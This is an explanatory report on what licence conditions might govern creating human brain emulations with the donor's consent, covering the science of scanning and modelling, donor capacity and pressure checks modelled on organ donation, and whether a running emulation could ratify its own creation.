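# Licensing conditions for creating human brain emulations by consent

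## What would the licence permit, and whom must it protect?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing the working of a particular brain in software. A human brain emulation would be a program that matches one person's brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has made one. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a worldwide ban on work that could give machines conscious experience. Such a sentience ban would stop people from becoming emulations even if they wanted to.

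A consent exception is a clause in a sentience ban that would permit human brain emulations. A person could consent to having their own brain copied, and whoever made and kept the copy would need a licence with conditions. No country is known to have such a licence. Some of the conditions under discussion come from work on emulations or on software minds in general. Others are drawn by analogy from fields such as medical research, where regulators have long experience of consent and its limits.

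### Scan, model, run

Bartlomiej Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), following Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), describes brain emulation as scanning the structure of one brain in detail, building a software model with the same internal causal structure, and running the model on suitable hardware.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the engineering. Researchers first record the living brain's activity, because a wiring diagram alone does not show how each cell responds to its inputs. After death they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software and human proofreaders then trace each nerve cell (neuron) and each junction between neurons (synapse), and the resulting record is called the scan. This process destroys the brain,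 so with foreseeable methods the donor, the person whose brain it was, is dead before the emulation starts.

Modellers then turn the map into equations. A simple model treats each neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, while a more detailed one tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. The modellers tune the unknown values until the model's activity matches the recordings. Where they have no recordings, they must infer the values from the brain's structure, which leaves many undetermined. During each period of operation, called a run, a computer calculates moment by moment what every neuron does next, while a simulated or robotic body supplies sensory input and carries out movements.

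Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the brain because the same internal causes produce its behaviour. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which can copy the writer's style. If a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the language model will probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

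A computer can store the complete condition of a running program as a file. For an emulation, that file is called a saved state, and it gives the holder (the person or body that controls the files and the hardware) powers that nobody has over a biological person. The holder could restart the emulation from last Tuesday, and it would remember nothing since. The holder could also start a thousand runs from one file, each with the same memories up to that point. An emulation paused for ten years would not notice until it learned the date. The holder could also change the speed factor, which is the number of days an emulation experiences for each calendar day. At a speed factor of 50, the emulation would experience almost a year in a calendar week.

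Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one, and that experienced time grows in proportion to the speed of the computation. If they are right, permission to "make one emulation" sets almost no limit on the amount of experience created, so the licence would also have to cap the number of runs and their speed.

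### How far the science has come

The roundworm *C. elegans*, the smallest animal studied in brain emulation, has 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped its nervous system about ten times, and models that join the map to a simulated body and environment reproduce some basic behaviours. Bradley and Saad, in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), note that these models followed years of unsuccessful effort and are still imperfect and limited in the behaviours they cover. Nobody has yet recorded much more than half of the worm's neurons at the same time.

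Work on the adult fruit fly has moved faster. Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole fly brain in 2024. The model was simple, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Every neuron had identical properties, and the team took the strength of each connection from the wiring map and multiplied it by a single constant, found by trial and error. The model still displayed simple behaviours, and Zanichelli and colleagues credit whole-brain fly models with predicting how circuits for feeding and grooming respond.

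In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, announced that it had connected a fly brain model of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body and planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had published code based on Shiu's 2024 paper but had not released the new part, the link to the body. A map of the male fly's whole brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons, followed in September. Programmers promptly wired it into video games, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. By October, *FPGAFly* (2026) described a fly map of that size running on one chip.

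Mineault examined the demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The developer of one of them, a fly that plays a rhythm game, conceded that it had learned a single music track, could not play others and made little use of what the fly "saw". The underlying problem is that the wiring map gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes or what electrical properties each cell has. Mineault describes a complete loop from the senses to movement, in an intact wiring map, as still a research problem.

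Brain reconstruction in mammals is barely past the proof-of-concept stage. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, or 0.00007% of the brain, and proofreaders have finished 104 neurons out of some 16,000 identified cells in it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a whole human scan would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of storage (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish.

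Better machines may overcome the limits of money and storage, and AI tools have already cut error rates in tracing by a factor of ten or more. Progress on two other obstacles is harder to predict. No one can record every neuron of a mammalian brain at once, and physical constraints make that extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Modellers would instead have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape and connections, which no one can yet do reliably. Any date for the first human emulation would therefore be a guess about future discoveries, and it can't be extrapolated from work on the fly brain. Bradley and Saad say only that useful emulations are "not imminent".

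Some possible donors are already dead. Biostasis is the practice of preserving people after legal death in the hope of later revival. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work in the field. As a group, they thought emulation was the method of revival most likely to arrive first, though they disagreed on whether it would truly bring the person back. McKenzie and colleagues warn that people in the field are probably more optimistic than scientists at large. Even so, a licensing body might one day receive an application on behalf of someone whose brain has been stored for decades and whose wishes are known only from written records.

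### The ban, and whether it reaches emulations

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" the emergence of conscious experience on artificial hardware, which he calls synthetic phenomenology. In *Should we fear the future of artificial intelligence?* (2018), he recommended that the European Union ban such research on its territory and seek international agreements.

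Metzinger argues that nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons. Conscious machines could vastly increase suffering, perhaps irrevocably, because there may be a great many of them. Nobody can calculate the risk, since there is no accepted theory of consciousness and no account of suffering that applies to hardware other than brains. He concludes that governments should forbid the research and meanwhile fund work that reduces this ignorance. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) disputes his reasoning as a category error. Metzinger expects the ban to change as knowledge grows. Governments might lift it before 2050, extend it, or replace it with more precise constraints.

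A consent exception would be one such refinement, but it fits his reasoning awkwardly. He worries about the amount of suffering and how little anyone knows about it, and a donor's consent changes neither. An exception could satisfy him only if the other licence conditions kept the suffering small and made it detectable.

The exception is also needed only if an accurate emulation would or might be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman think it would be, because they hold that consciousness depends on the structure of a computation and that a silicon chip can carry that structure as well as a neuron can. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum disputed this in 2022. As Chomanski summarises him, consciousness may depend on features of the brain's material, such as how neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. If so, copying only the connections between neurons would not be enough, and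 an emulation would need far finer detail to have any chance of being conscious.

Asking the emulation would not resolve the dispute, because an accurate copy of a person who complains of toothache will also complain of toothache, whether or not the copy feels anything. The licence conditions rest on the assumption that an accurate emulation is conscious. A regulator who wrongly makes that assumption burdens licence holders needlessly, but one who wrongly rejects it leaves a suffering person without protection.

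A search in October 2026 found no law that forbids creating sentient digital systems, so the consent exception would be an exception to a rule that no legislature appears to have passed. Legislators in at least nine US states have introduced or passed measures that deny AI consciousness, personhood or moral status, according to Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), but these measures concern what the law recognises, not what may be built. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*, for example, would treat AI systems as non-sentient for all purposes of state law, but companies could still build them. A federal bill from September 2026 would ban the development of superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but it presumably wouldn't cover an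 emulation with ordinary human abilities.

### Donor, emulation and holder

Three parties would have a stake in each licence. The donor has an interest in knowing what the scan involves, deciding freely, and what happens to their memories, which may include other people's secrets. The emulation has an interest in how each of its runs goes, whether it continues, and what work it must do. The licence holder wants a return on the expense, which might be research results, income, or the company of a dead relative.

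Suppose Ines, a translator with a terminal illness, signs a form allowing a company to use her emulation for ten years. She is of sound mind, understands that the scan will destroy her brain, and is under no pressure. After her death, the emulation starts up with all her memories, including the memory of signing. Without breaking any term of the form, the company starts 100 runs from one saved state, each at 10 times the speed of a biological brain, and deletes any run whose output drops. Together, the runs experience 1,000 years of work per calendar year.

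Ines made a valid choice about her body and her death. Because she is dead, the consequences of the other terms fall on the runs, each of which has its own experiences from its first minutes. Chomanski observes that an emulation cannot accept or reject its creation beforehand, so its dependence on the holder is imposed on it, unlike a passenger's dependence on a pilot.

The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt took the opposite view in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, a 2011 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. She argued that the original and the copy are one person in two places. If so, any pain falls on the person who chose it, and the original's consent is enough, as it is for cosmetic surgery.

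The surgical comparison is not enough to support Rothblatt's argument. A patient who has agreed to an operation can still refuse it on the day, and courts generally do not force people to keep working because they once promised to. If Ines and her emulation are the same person, then when the emulation objects, Ines has changed her mind, and her signature shows only what she wanted earlier. The claim that they are the same person therefore supports the emulation's right to withdraw at least as clearly as the donor's right to begin.

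Bostrom and Shulman accept part of Rothblatt's premise, since they think emulation can amount to survival for the person emulated. But they judge informed consent "not reliably sufficient" to protect digital minds. They worry that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into a huge exploited class if employers wanted such workers. A company choosing among donors would have reason to look for that temperament, and the donor it picked might consent sincerely.

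### The conditions that authors have proposed

The proposals cover different kinds of minds. Rothblatt wrote about "mindclones", software minds that start from a person's stored digital records, so they are closer to the diary case than to a brain scan. Bostrom and Shulman wrote about digital minds of every kind, including emulations, and offered their propositions "very tentatively". Only Sandberg and Chomanski made emulation their main subject.

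| Licence condition | What it would require | Who proposed it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on the donor | Informed, competent and free consent before the scan | Rothblatt, in the IEET essay, asks for full disclosure of risks to people who donate their records. Tests of competence and pressure come by analogy from medicine. |
| Ratification | Approval by the emulation, once it runs, of its having been created | Rothblatt proposed in 2012 that the software mind renew the original's consent. Bostrom and Shulman say that minds able to judge their own creation should be likely to approve of it. |
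| Exit option | A guaranteed way to refuse a task, change holder, be paused or be ended | Bostrom and Shulman would allow no work without informed consent from any AI capable of giving it. Rothblatt proposes a "sleep-mode" for a mindclone in distress. |
| Welfare standards | A minimum quality of life in every run | Bostrom and Shulman want rules against creating minds that would not have adequately good lives. Sandberg offers a principle of analogy for the treatment of emulated animals. |
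| Limits on holders | Rules on who may control an emulation | Chomanski argues, for emulations, that competing institutions would protect them better than one central body. |
| Independent inspection | Outside access to the hardware and the runs | Bostrom and Shulman want society to be able to monitor privately owned computers that could house digital minds. |
| Staged creation | Short, partial trials first, to limit the harm to flawed emulations: ones that run but are damaged, confused or distressed | Rothblatt, in the IEET essay, proposes graduated approval by ethics committees and certification by a regulator, for mindclones. |

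The checks on the donor are the only conditions that protect the donor. The others protect the emulation, mainly from the holder, who would also apply for the licence, pay for the hardware and control most of what a regulator could learn about the runs.

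## How can a regulator check that a donor is competent and free?

A regulator has to check whether the donor is able to make this decision, whether they understand what they are deciding, and whether anyone who stands to gain from the emulation has influenced them. A donor may meet one condition but not another, as when an engineer understands every step of the scan but signs because her employer expects it.

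Rothblatt called for informed consent but gave no procedure for testing it. The procedures described here are drawn by analogy from the law on mental capacity and from living organ donation, where people with no stake in the transplant already interview prospective donors, who would undergo a risky operation with no medical benefit to themselves.

### The legal test of capacity

In England and Wales the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the test. A person lacks capacity to decide a matter if, "at the material time", an impairment or disturbance of their mind or brain leaves them unable to decide it. A temporary impairment counts as much as a permanent one. People are unable to decide if they cannot do any one of these things:

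- understand the relevant information, when someone explains it in a way that suits them
- retain it, if only for a short period
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision
- communicate the decision, by speech, sign language or any other means

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or not deciding. An assessor may not infer incapacity merely from someone's age, appearance or medical condition. Courts settle disputes on the balance of probabilities, so they need only find that incapacity is more likely than not.

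Because the test applies to one decision at one time, a patient might be unable to weigh up a brain scan on Monday but able to on Thursday. Under the test, a person can lack capacity only if they have an impairment. A healthy adult whose reasons seem foolish to everyone still has capacity, so the test cannot screen out rash donors.

Trained assessors agree closely when they use a structured interview. The most common is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. The interviewer tells patients about their own disorder and a proposed treatment, then scores how well they understand, reason and state a choice, and whether they accept that the information applies to them ("appreciation"). *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013) reports correlations between raters of 0.93 to 1 on individual items for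 39 psychiatric inpatients, where 1 is perfect. Those with more severe symptoms reasoned less well. In *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, a study of patients in secure hospitals, trained psychiatrists reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is also perfect) above 0.946.

These figures probably overstate how well the test would work for a licensing body. The psychiatrists in the secure hospitals interviewed patients jointly, so both heard the same answers. *The interRAI Suite of Mental Health Assessment Instruments* describes a stricter method, in which assessors see the patient separately and have no contact with each other, because working in pairs can inflate agreement. The secure-hospital study also excluded people with delirium or dementia, who might make up a good share of those applying for emulation near the end of life. For dementia, *Project DECIDE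 II* has yet to measure how often care managers agree with physicians and psychotherapists about capacity. The plan is for an expert to give a second judgment from recordings of the care managers' conversations. A licensing body could copy that method cheaply, and the recording would still be available after the donor's death.

Even if assessors agreed perfectly, that would only show that they apply the same standard, and they could all be wrong. No one has tried these tools on a decision as strange as consenting to be emulated.

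### How organ donation checks for pressure

In the United Kingdom it is a crime to transplant an organ from a living person unless the Human Tissue Authority, a public regulator, has approved the donation. The donor's doctor refers each case, and an Independent Assessor then interviews the people involved. According to the Authority's *Guidance to Independent Assessors* (2015, updated 2024), assessors need no medical qualification, but the Authority trains and accredits them, and they may have no connection with the donor, the recipient or the clinical team. They do not see medical notes, because the doctors judge whether the donor is fit for surgery.

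The assessor interviews the donor alone, then the recipient alone, then usually both together to watch how they interact. By law the donor interview must cover what the donor knows about the operation and its risks, who explained them, and what qualifications that person had. It must also cover whether the donor can understand the explanation and whether they understand that they may withdraw at any time before the surgeon removes the organ. Assessors may prompt the donor but not supply the answers. If a donor seems not to understand, the assessor pauses the interview so that a doctor can explain again.

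The assessor also asks about pressure and payment. The Authority defines duress as pressure that has overridden the donor's will, so that they can no longer decide independently. The Authority seldom withholds approval because of pressure that donors put on themselves. A reward is "any financial or other material advantage", however small, and it may come from a third party such as a charity or a faith group. Donors may recover travel costs and lost earnings. The guidance gives the example of a recipient who pays for a family holiday that includes the donor after the transplant. The assessor has to find out whether the holiday had no effect on the donor's decision or was the only reason for it.

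Some of the rules guard against interference with the interview. Relatives may never interpret. In a video interview, the assessor asks the donor to pan the camera around the room to show that nobody else is there. The assessor sends the findings to the Authority, not to the clinical team. If the transplant has not happened within 12 months of approval, an assessor telephones the donor to confirm that they still understand the risks and want to go ahead.

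The United States relies on an independent living donor advocate, whom the hospital removing the organ must provide. Transplant programmes need federal approval, and the conditions in *The Standard Organ Transplant Program Survey Protocol* (2026), issued by CMS, which runs the Medicare public insurance scheme, include one on the rights of living donors. *The independent living donor advocate* (Hays), guidance from a group within the American Society of Transplantation, describes the role as mandatory and supportive but poorly defined, with hospitals interpreting the rules differently. It recommends that hospitals choose advocates for a particular set of skills rather than their profession.

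The American advocate takes the donor's side within the hospital, while the British assessor reports on the donor to an outside body that can refuse permission. An emulation licence could use both. The advocate would start early, when a hesitant donor most needs an ally, and the assessor would join at the end, with no earlier involvement in the case.

### Eleven hundred approvals a year and no refusals

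The Human Tissue Authority approved 1,006 living donations in the year to March 2022, 1,069 the next year and 1,119 the year after, according to its *2023/24 review*. Porter, in *Key Insights on Living Organ Donation in 2024*, reports 1,105 for the 2024 calendar year. The Authority said in its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2022) that it had refused no applications between January 2017 and December 2021.

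A check that never fails anyone can still be useful, because weak cases can drop out before a decision. When a donor tells the assessor that they want to stop, the doctor withdraws the referral and the Authority has nothing to refuse. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) records 2,849 living donors over the three years to March 2024, about 11% fewer than the 3,194 approvals. Illness, delay and changes of mind could all contribute to the gap, but the totals do not separate them.

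Two linked cases show what the interviews can miss. In March 2023 a London court convicted a Nigerian politician, his wife and a doctor, Obinna Obeta, of conspiring to bring a young man to Britain for his kidney. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, they passed him off as the cousin of the politician's daughter and coached him to give false answers. A hospital consultant became suspicious and stopped the transplant. The consultant had learned that the man had received no counselling about the risks and had no money for lifelong care, The Journal reported from the trial. But the judge noted in *R v Obeta and others* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2023) that no one at the hospital told the police or the safeguarding team.

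Obeta had already received a kidney himself in 2021, from a donor he falsely called his cousin. TheCable's *Doctor who acted as middleman for Ekweremadu had kidney transplant in 2021* quotes the judge's finding that he had fabricated an affidavit and coached the donor to lie. The lie deceived both the clinicians and the independent assessors. So the Authority approved at least one donor it should have stopped, in a period when it refused nobody. It no longer accepts unsupported affidavits, and it now requires assessors to take refresher training on trafficking.

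Pressure from an emulation company would be harder to detect than Obeta's fraud, which depended on a false family relationship that documents can expose. An employer or investor can pressure a donor without falsifying anything. The company would also have money, lawyers and perhaps years to prepare the donor. Assessors would therefore need to be more independent of the applicant than British assessors are of hospitals. The Authority has no budget to pay British assessors, so the hospital supplies their room, email address and any fee. A licensing body could instead charge every applicant a flat fee and pay the assessor itself, whatever the result.

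### What the donor would have to understand

The Human Tissue Authority's *Code F Part one* (2025) entitles organ donors to the information they need to make a decision that is right for them. A kidney surgeon can draw on the outcomes of thousands of earlier operations, and nobody has any outcomes for emulation. Sandberg's discussion in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* likens a destructive scan to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of success. A regulator would have to write down what is known and what is not, and keep the statement up to date. A donor should then be able to explain these points in their own words:

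- The scan destroys the brain. If it takes place before natural death, it will kill the donor, and nobody can reverse it if the emulation never works.
- Nobody can give honest odds. The scan may sit in storage for decades or prove useless.
- The emulation may not be the donor. Some philosophers expect the donor to survive as the emulation. Others expect the donor to die while someone else wakes with the same memories, or while a program runs that feels nothing.
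- The emulation may be flawed, and too confused to say what is wrong. The donor needs to decide what instructions to leave for that case.
- One signature may commit many runs, at speeds that the holder chooses.
- The emulation may come to disagree with the donor. It may regret the scan, refuse work that the donor agreed to, or want to end its existence.
- The donor cannot leave other people's secrets out of the scan.
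- Nobody can withdraw on their own behalf once the scanning team starts to preserve the brain.

Reciting the list of risks would not be enough, because a donor might repeat that early emulations may be damaged while privately feeling sure that theirs will be fine. The "appreciation" part of the MacArthur interview is designed to test for this gap. The assessor could ask about a bad outcome for the donor's own emulation, such as "What would you want us to do if your emulation woke up, recognised your daughter and begged us to switch it off?"

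Beliefs about survival are harder to assess. A donor may be certain that they will wake up inside the computer. Rothblatt would agree, and an assessor should not fail someone for a position that serious writers defend. But the donor must know that others dispute it, and the assessor could ask whether they would still go ahead if the others were right. A donor who says no understands the choice and is risking their life on a disputed theory. The capacity test does not forbid this, so the regulator would have to decide in advance whether to allow it.

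Organ assessors also record who informed the donor and how that person was qualified. For years, the only people able to explain a scan might work for the company that sells it. The licensing body would need to employ its own expert so that donors don't learn the risks from someone with an interest in selling the scan.

### Two applicants

Daniel is 40 and healthy, and works as an engineer for the company that would emulate him. The capacity test would not exclude him, because he has no impairment, and he probably understands the procedure better than his assessor does. It is harder to judge whether he is free to refuse. The company pays his salary and may have given him shares that would rise in value if the emulation worked, and he would disappoint friends who work there if he backed out.

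The organ rules were not designed for cases where the donor's employer benefits. The British list of relationships between donor and recipient includes "work colleague", but that covers a person who gives a kidney to someone at the next desk. The nearest equivalent of the joint interview would be to question Daniel's manager, and then watch the two of them discuss what will happen to Daniel's job if he says no. The definition of reward would cover the shares and any payment to his family, but not his enthusiasm. If he has come to believe in the project after ten years among colleagues who believe in it, no one has overborne his will in the Authority's sense.

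The licence could bar holders from emulating their own current or recent employees, contractors or investors. This flat rule would be safer than an interview that tries to measure loyalty. Daniel could still apply through an unconnected holder, but a young industry might have none, and the rule would then turn away some sincere volunteers.

No donor check can remove the further objection that the scan would kill Daniel. The Authority deals with donations of a kidney, part of a liver, a section of bowel or a uterus, which donors are expected to survive. Even Rothblatt, in the IEET essay, limits the right to do as one pleases with one's body to cases where no doctor has to inflict harm "without a countervailing benefit". Countries that permit assisted dying generally reserve it for people who are gravely ill. A regulator would probably tell Daniel to sign now and wait to be scanned until he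 dies of something else. His consent might then be forty years old when the company used it, so regular interviews for the rest of his life would need to replace the 12-month telephone call.

Ruth is dying of cancer that has spread to her brain. On some mornings she is lucid, and by evening she often does not know where she is. The law requires only that she have capacity when she makes the decision and retain the information long enough to use it. An assessor could visit on several good mornings, ask the same questions each time, and record the answers for a second assessor who has never met her. If she gives the same reasons on four separate days, that is stronger evidence of competence than one fluent interview with Daniel.

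A problem arises if a donor permanently loses capacity between the last interview and the scan, then becomes frightened on the day and refuses. The licence could require capacity for consent but not for refusal, so that any objection would stop the scan until she was lucid enough to consent again. That rule might let an hour of delirium override a wish she had held steadily for months. But the opposite rule would have staff restrain a terrified woman and destroy her brain because she had signed a form, and few regulators would want to defend that.

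If a donor lacks capacity, nobody else could easily consent for her. The Act requires decisions to be made in her best interests. The decision-maker must consider any written statement she made while competent, but need not follow it. If the decision concerns life-sustaining treatment, the decision-maker must not be motivated by a desire to bring about her death. A scan before death would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

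### Withdrawal ends when the scan begins

Living organ donors can change their minds until the surgeon removes the organ, and afterwards they can still complain, sue or testify. The scan removes both protections because it kills the donor. Most of what the donor agreed to, including the tracing, the modelling and the first run, may still be years away, and no one else has a right to call it off.

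The first step, recording the living brain's activity, need not harm the donor, so a licence could spread the recordings over several months and require a new interview before each session. Each session the donor attends is a small piece of evidence that they still want to go on. A patient with weeks to live would need a shorter schedule, with fewer chances to withdraw.

After the scan, the donor's right to stop could pass to someone they had named. English law lets people appoint an attorney to decide for them when they lose capacity, but that power ends at death, so the licence conditions would have to include a similar power that continues afterwards. The named person could be held to Rothblatt's test for anyone who consents on another's behalf, which requires them to care about the patient's interests and not be chiefly concerned with the success of the experiment. Heirs who stand to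 earn from the emulation's work would fail this test, and so might heirs who fear that an emulation would reclaim inherited property. The named person should be able to delay the first run but not delete the scan, because a donor who saw the scan as their only way to survive would regard deletion as being killed.

After the scan, an accurate emulation could still serve as a witness to the donor's state of mind. It would remember the interviews and whether a manager had rehearsed the answers with the donor beforehand. It could tell a regulator what the assessor missed, but only if the holder, who controls all its communication with the outside world, allows it to speak.

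### Who the check shuts out, and what a pass can hide

Seriously ill people have the most reason to apply because they have the least to lose from a scan, but they are also the most likely to fail a competence assessment. *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy* reports that 28 of 114 older people with blood cancer (24.6%) showed some degree of incapacity in a structured interview. Of those 28, 14 were only one level below full competence. A cautious regulator would reject all 28, while a lenient one might accept those 14.

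Requiring more assessors to agree reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. Suppose that 1,000 ill people apply, that 250 lack capacity, and that an assessor judges correctly nine times in ten. One assessor would wrongly pass 25 people and wrongly refuse 75. If two assessors had to agree to pass an applicant, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would wrongly pass only two or three people but wrongly refuse about 140. Using two assessors looks better for an irreversible act, but each of those 140 people would lose what may have seemed their only chance to go on living. They would need a quick appeal to a new assessor, because a dying applicant cannot wait months for a hearing.

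A regulator cannot interview donors who died before any check existed. For a brain already in storage, it could read the person's letters and membership forms, but the legal test concerns their abilities when they made the decision, which these documents may not show. The regulator could refuse to license any such case, or accept written wishes as weaker evidence and require stronger protections for the emulation.

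The most likely misuse of a good donor check is to treat a pass as approval of the whole project. A holder accused of mistreating an emulation would produce the assessor's report, the recordings and the signature. These would all be genuine, but they would be evidence only that the donor, now dead, freely agreed to a scan, not of how any run has gone since. The check may even help a company find the compliant donors who worry Bostrom and Shulman, since eager, untroubled applicants pass most easily. To limit the misuse, the licensing body could issue a certificate that authorises only the scan, and require a separate decision before the first run.

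## Can an emulation approve its own creation after it starts running?

If the donor's certificate authorises only the scan, someone must still decide whether the emulation may keep running once it has started, and the emulation is the obvious person to ask. Ratification is the emulation's approval of its own creation, given after it starts running.

Ratification differs from consent because it comes after the act. An emulation cannot prevent its creation the way a patient can prevent an operation, because nobody can ask it until it exists. By the time it refuses, it has already woken up, learned that the donor is dead and spent hours or days in a computer that somebody else controls. Its approval can still excuse the people who made it, much as an injured person can decide not to sue, and its refusal can end the holder's permission to continue. But a regulator who expects a refusal has to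 stop the project before the first run.

### Rothblatt's two answers

Rothblatt claimed in the IEET essay that donor and copy are one person, so on her view a mindclone has nothing to approve. She described its awakening as "not a new consciousness but an expansion of an existing consciousness" and compared it to a profound education. Reading about wartime atrocities had made her cry and changed her, but she had chosen to read about them, and the mind that changed was her own. She set a stricter path for software minds that copy nobody, which would be new beings. A review board would have to be satisfied that they were not suffering as they became conscious.

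A year later, in 2012, Rothblatt judged her own mind-uploading experiment deficient on consent. The experiment collects volunteers' digital records in the hope that future software can turn each person's records into a conscious copy. Its consent form asks volunteers whether they agree to come back as software and whether they would also accept a new body. Rothblatt proposed that the software mind renew the original's consent at regular intervals, and that someone independent of the researchers obtain this consent.

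The comparison with education in the 2011 argument fails because the woman who read about atrocities was also the one who cried. A living donor would not feel her emulation's toothache, so she would be agreeing to pain for someone else, or at least for a part of herself that she cannot feel. Rothblatt had in mind an original who goes on living and enjoys having a second self, but a destructive scan leaves no original. If the donor survives as the emulation, only the emulation can speak for her. If she does not survive, the emulation is a new person who has agreed to nothing. In either case, the regulator should ask the emulation whether it approves of its creation.

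The argument also has trouble when one scan is run more than once. Suppose the company starts two runs from the scan of Ines, the translator, and one approves of its creation while the other refuses. If both are Ines, then Ines has both approved and refused. The company will point to the approval, but the claim that both runs are one person gives no reason to prefer either answer. A sensible rule would let each run answer for itself, which treats them as two people for this purpose.

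The 2012 proposal handles these cases better, but the word "renew" still implies that the emulation and the donor are the same person, since people can renew only consent they once gave. A licence can avoid the dispute over identity by requiring ratification instead, because the emulation can approve of what Ines did whether it is Ines or a new person who remembers being her.

### Doctors who ask afterwards

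Emergency researchers already use deferred consent. When a patient in a coma cannot agree to join a trial and the doctors cannot wait, they enrol the patient at once and ask for permission later, from the patient if they recover or from a relative if they do not.

Guinchard, Warpelin‐Decrausaz and colleagues (2020), in *Informed consent in critically ill adults participating to a randomized trial*, described how consent worked for 402 adults with impaired consciousness in four Swiss hospitals. The trial compared two ways of recording the brain's electrical activity. Before each enrolment, an independent doctor responsible for protecting the patient's interests signed a statement. The recordings ended by the third day. If a patient still could not decide after about a week, the team asked a relative for consent. If the patient recovered within six months, the team asked them directly. When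 either refused, the team had to destroy the data.

Twenty-four patients or relatives refused. The team excluded three more people because it never received a form and could not use an exception, so it lost 27 patients (6.7%). The refusal rate was probably higher among patients who answered for themselves. Of these, 132 recovered and agreed, and the team attributes 13 refusals to patients, which would be 9%. That figure is rough because the team had destroyed the records and could not always tell a patient's refusal from a relative's. Without the records, nobody could study why people refused. An emulation licence should require the reasons for a refusal to be kept, if the emulation agrees.

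In the six other trials that Guinchard and colleagues examined, refusals and withdrawals ranged from none to 23.2%. The procedure probably explains some of the difference. In a French trial in which doctors only had to inform relatives, 3 of 548 patients dropped out. In another French trial, of a drug for prolonged seizures, patients had to consent in writing afterwards, and 47 of 203 refused or withdrew. But a third French trial with nearly the same rules lost only 2 of 270. These rates vary too much to predict how many emulations would refuse, but they suggest that a regulator who made refusing difficult could mistake the low number of refusals for approval.

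Timing affected how often parents refused in a trial of extremely preterm infants. *Alternative consent methods used in the multinational, pragmatic, randomised clinical trial SafeBoosC-III* reports that 504 infants were enrolled by deferred consent, with parents asked afterwards, and the parents of 18 (4%) refused. Of 1,082 infants whose parents had agreed beforehand, the parents of only three (0.3%) withdrew. The comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, because parents who would have refused beforehand never entered the second group. Emulations would resemble both groups, because nobody could have asked them in advance but their donors all said yes.

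The same article lists five conditions for deferred consent to be acceptable. The treatment must meet an urgent medical need, have a favourable balance of benefit and risk, add little net risk and not conflict with the patient's values, and the researchers must ask for consent as soon as they reasonably can. Running an emulation of a willing donor would satisfy the condition about values, but it would probably fail on risk, at least in the early years. It would also fail on urgency, because a dying donor may need to be scanned within days but the stored scan can wait for years.

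Surveys suggest that people accept deferred consent less readily as the stakes rise. *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research* describes a low-risk Australian study in which 95.6% of participants said they would have agreed if asked first. In *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*, a systematic review, acceptance was as low as 50% even among the studies that reported positive views. The three studies that reported negative views all involved heart attack or stroke patients. One concerned an operation to remove a blood clot, and its high risk may have put people off. In *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, 26 of 32 people involved in a resuscitation trial (81.3%) supported asking later or not at all, though most of them had already signed a consent form for follow-up research.

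Medical researchers can respond to a refusal of consent by destroying the patient's data, but this is a bad model for emulations. The data on an emulation include the emulation itself, and it may object to its creation without wanting to die. In the protocol of a study of burned children, *Multicentre, longitudinal, observational cohort study to examine the relationship between neutrophil function*, parents answer within 48 hours of admission. If they refuse further involvement, the researchers ask separately whether they may keep the data already collected, and destroy them if the answer is no. Asking these two questions separately is a good model for emulations.

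### Contracts that minors make

Lawyers also use the word "ratification" for contracts. In most American states, people who sign a contract before turning 18 can cancel it, while an adult on the other side is bound by it. After turning 18 they can ratify it, either by saying so or by acting as though it were valid, for instance by keeping a car and paying the instalments. If they do nothing for long enough, courts usually treat the contract as ratified.

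A licence could be one-sided like this rule, with the holder having duties from the moment the emulation starts running and the emulation owing nothing until it ratifies. The car seller bears the risk of cancellation, and so has a reason to offer fair terms or refuse the sale. A holder who might lose the emulation and the money spent on it would have a similar reason to make the emulation's life worth approving.

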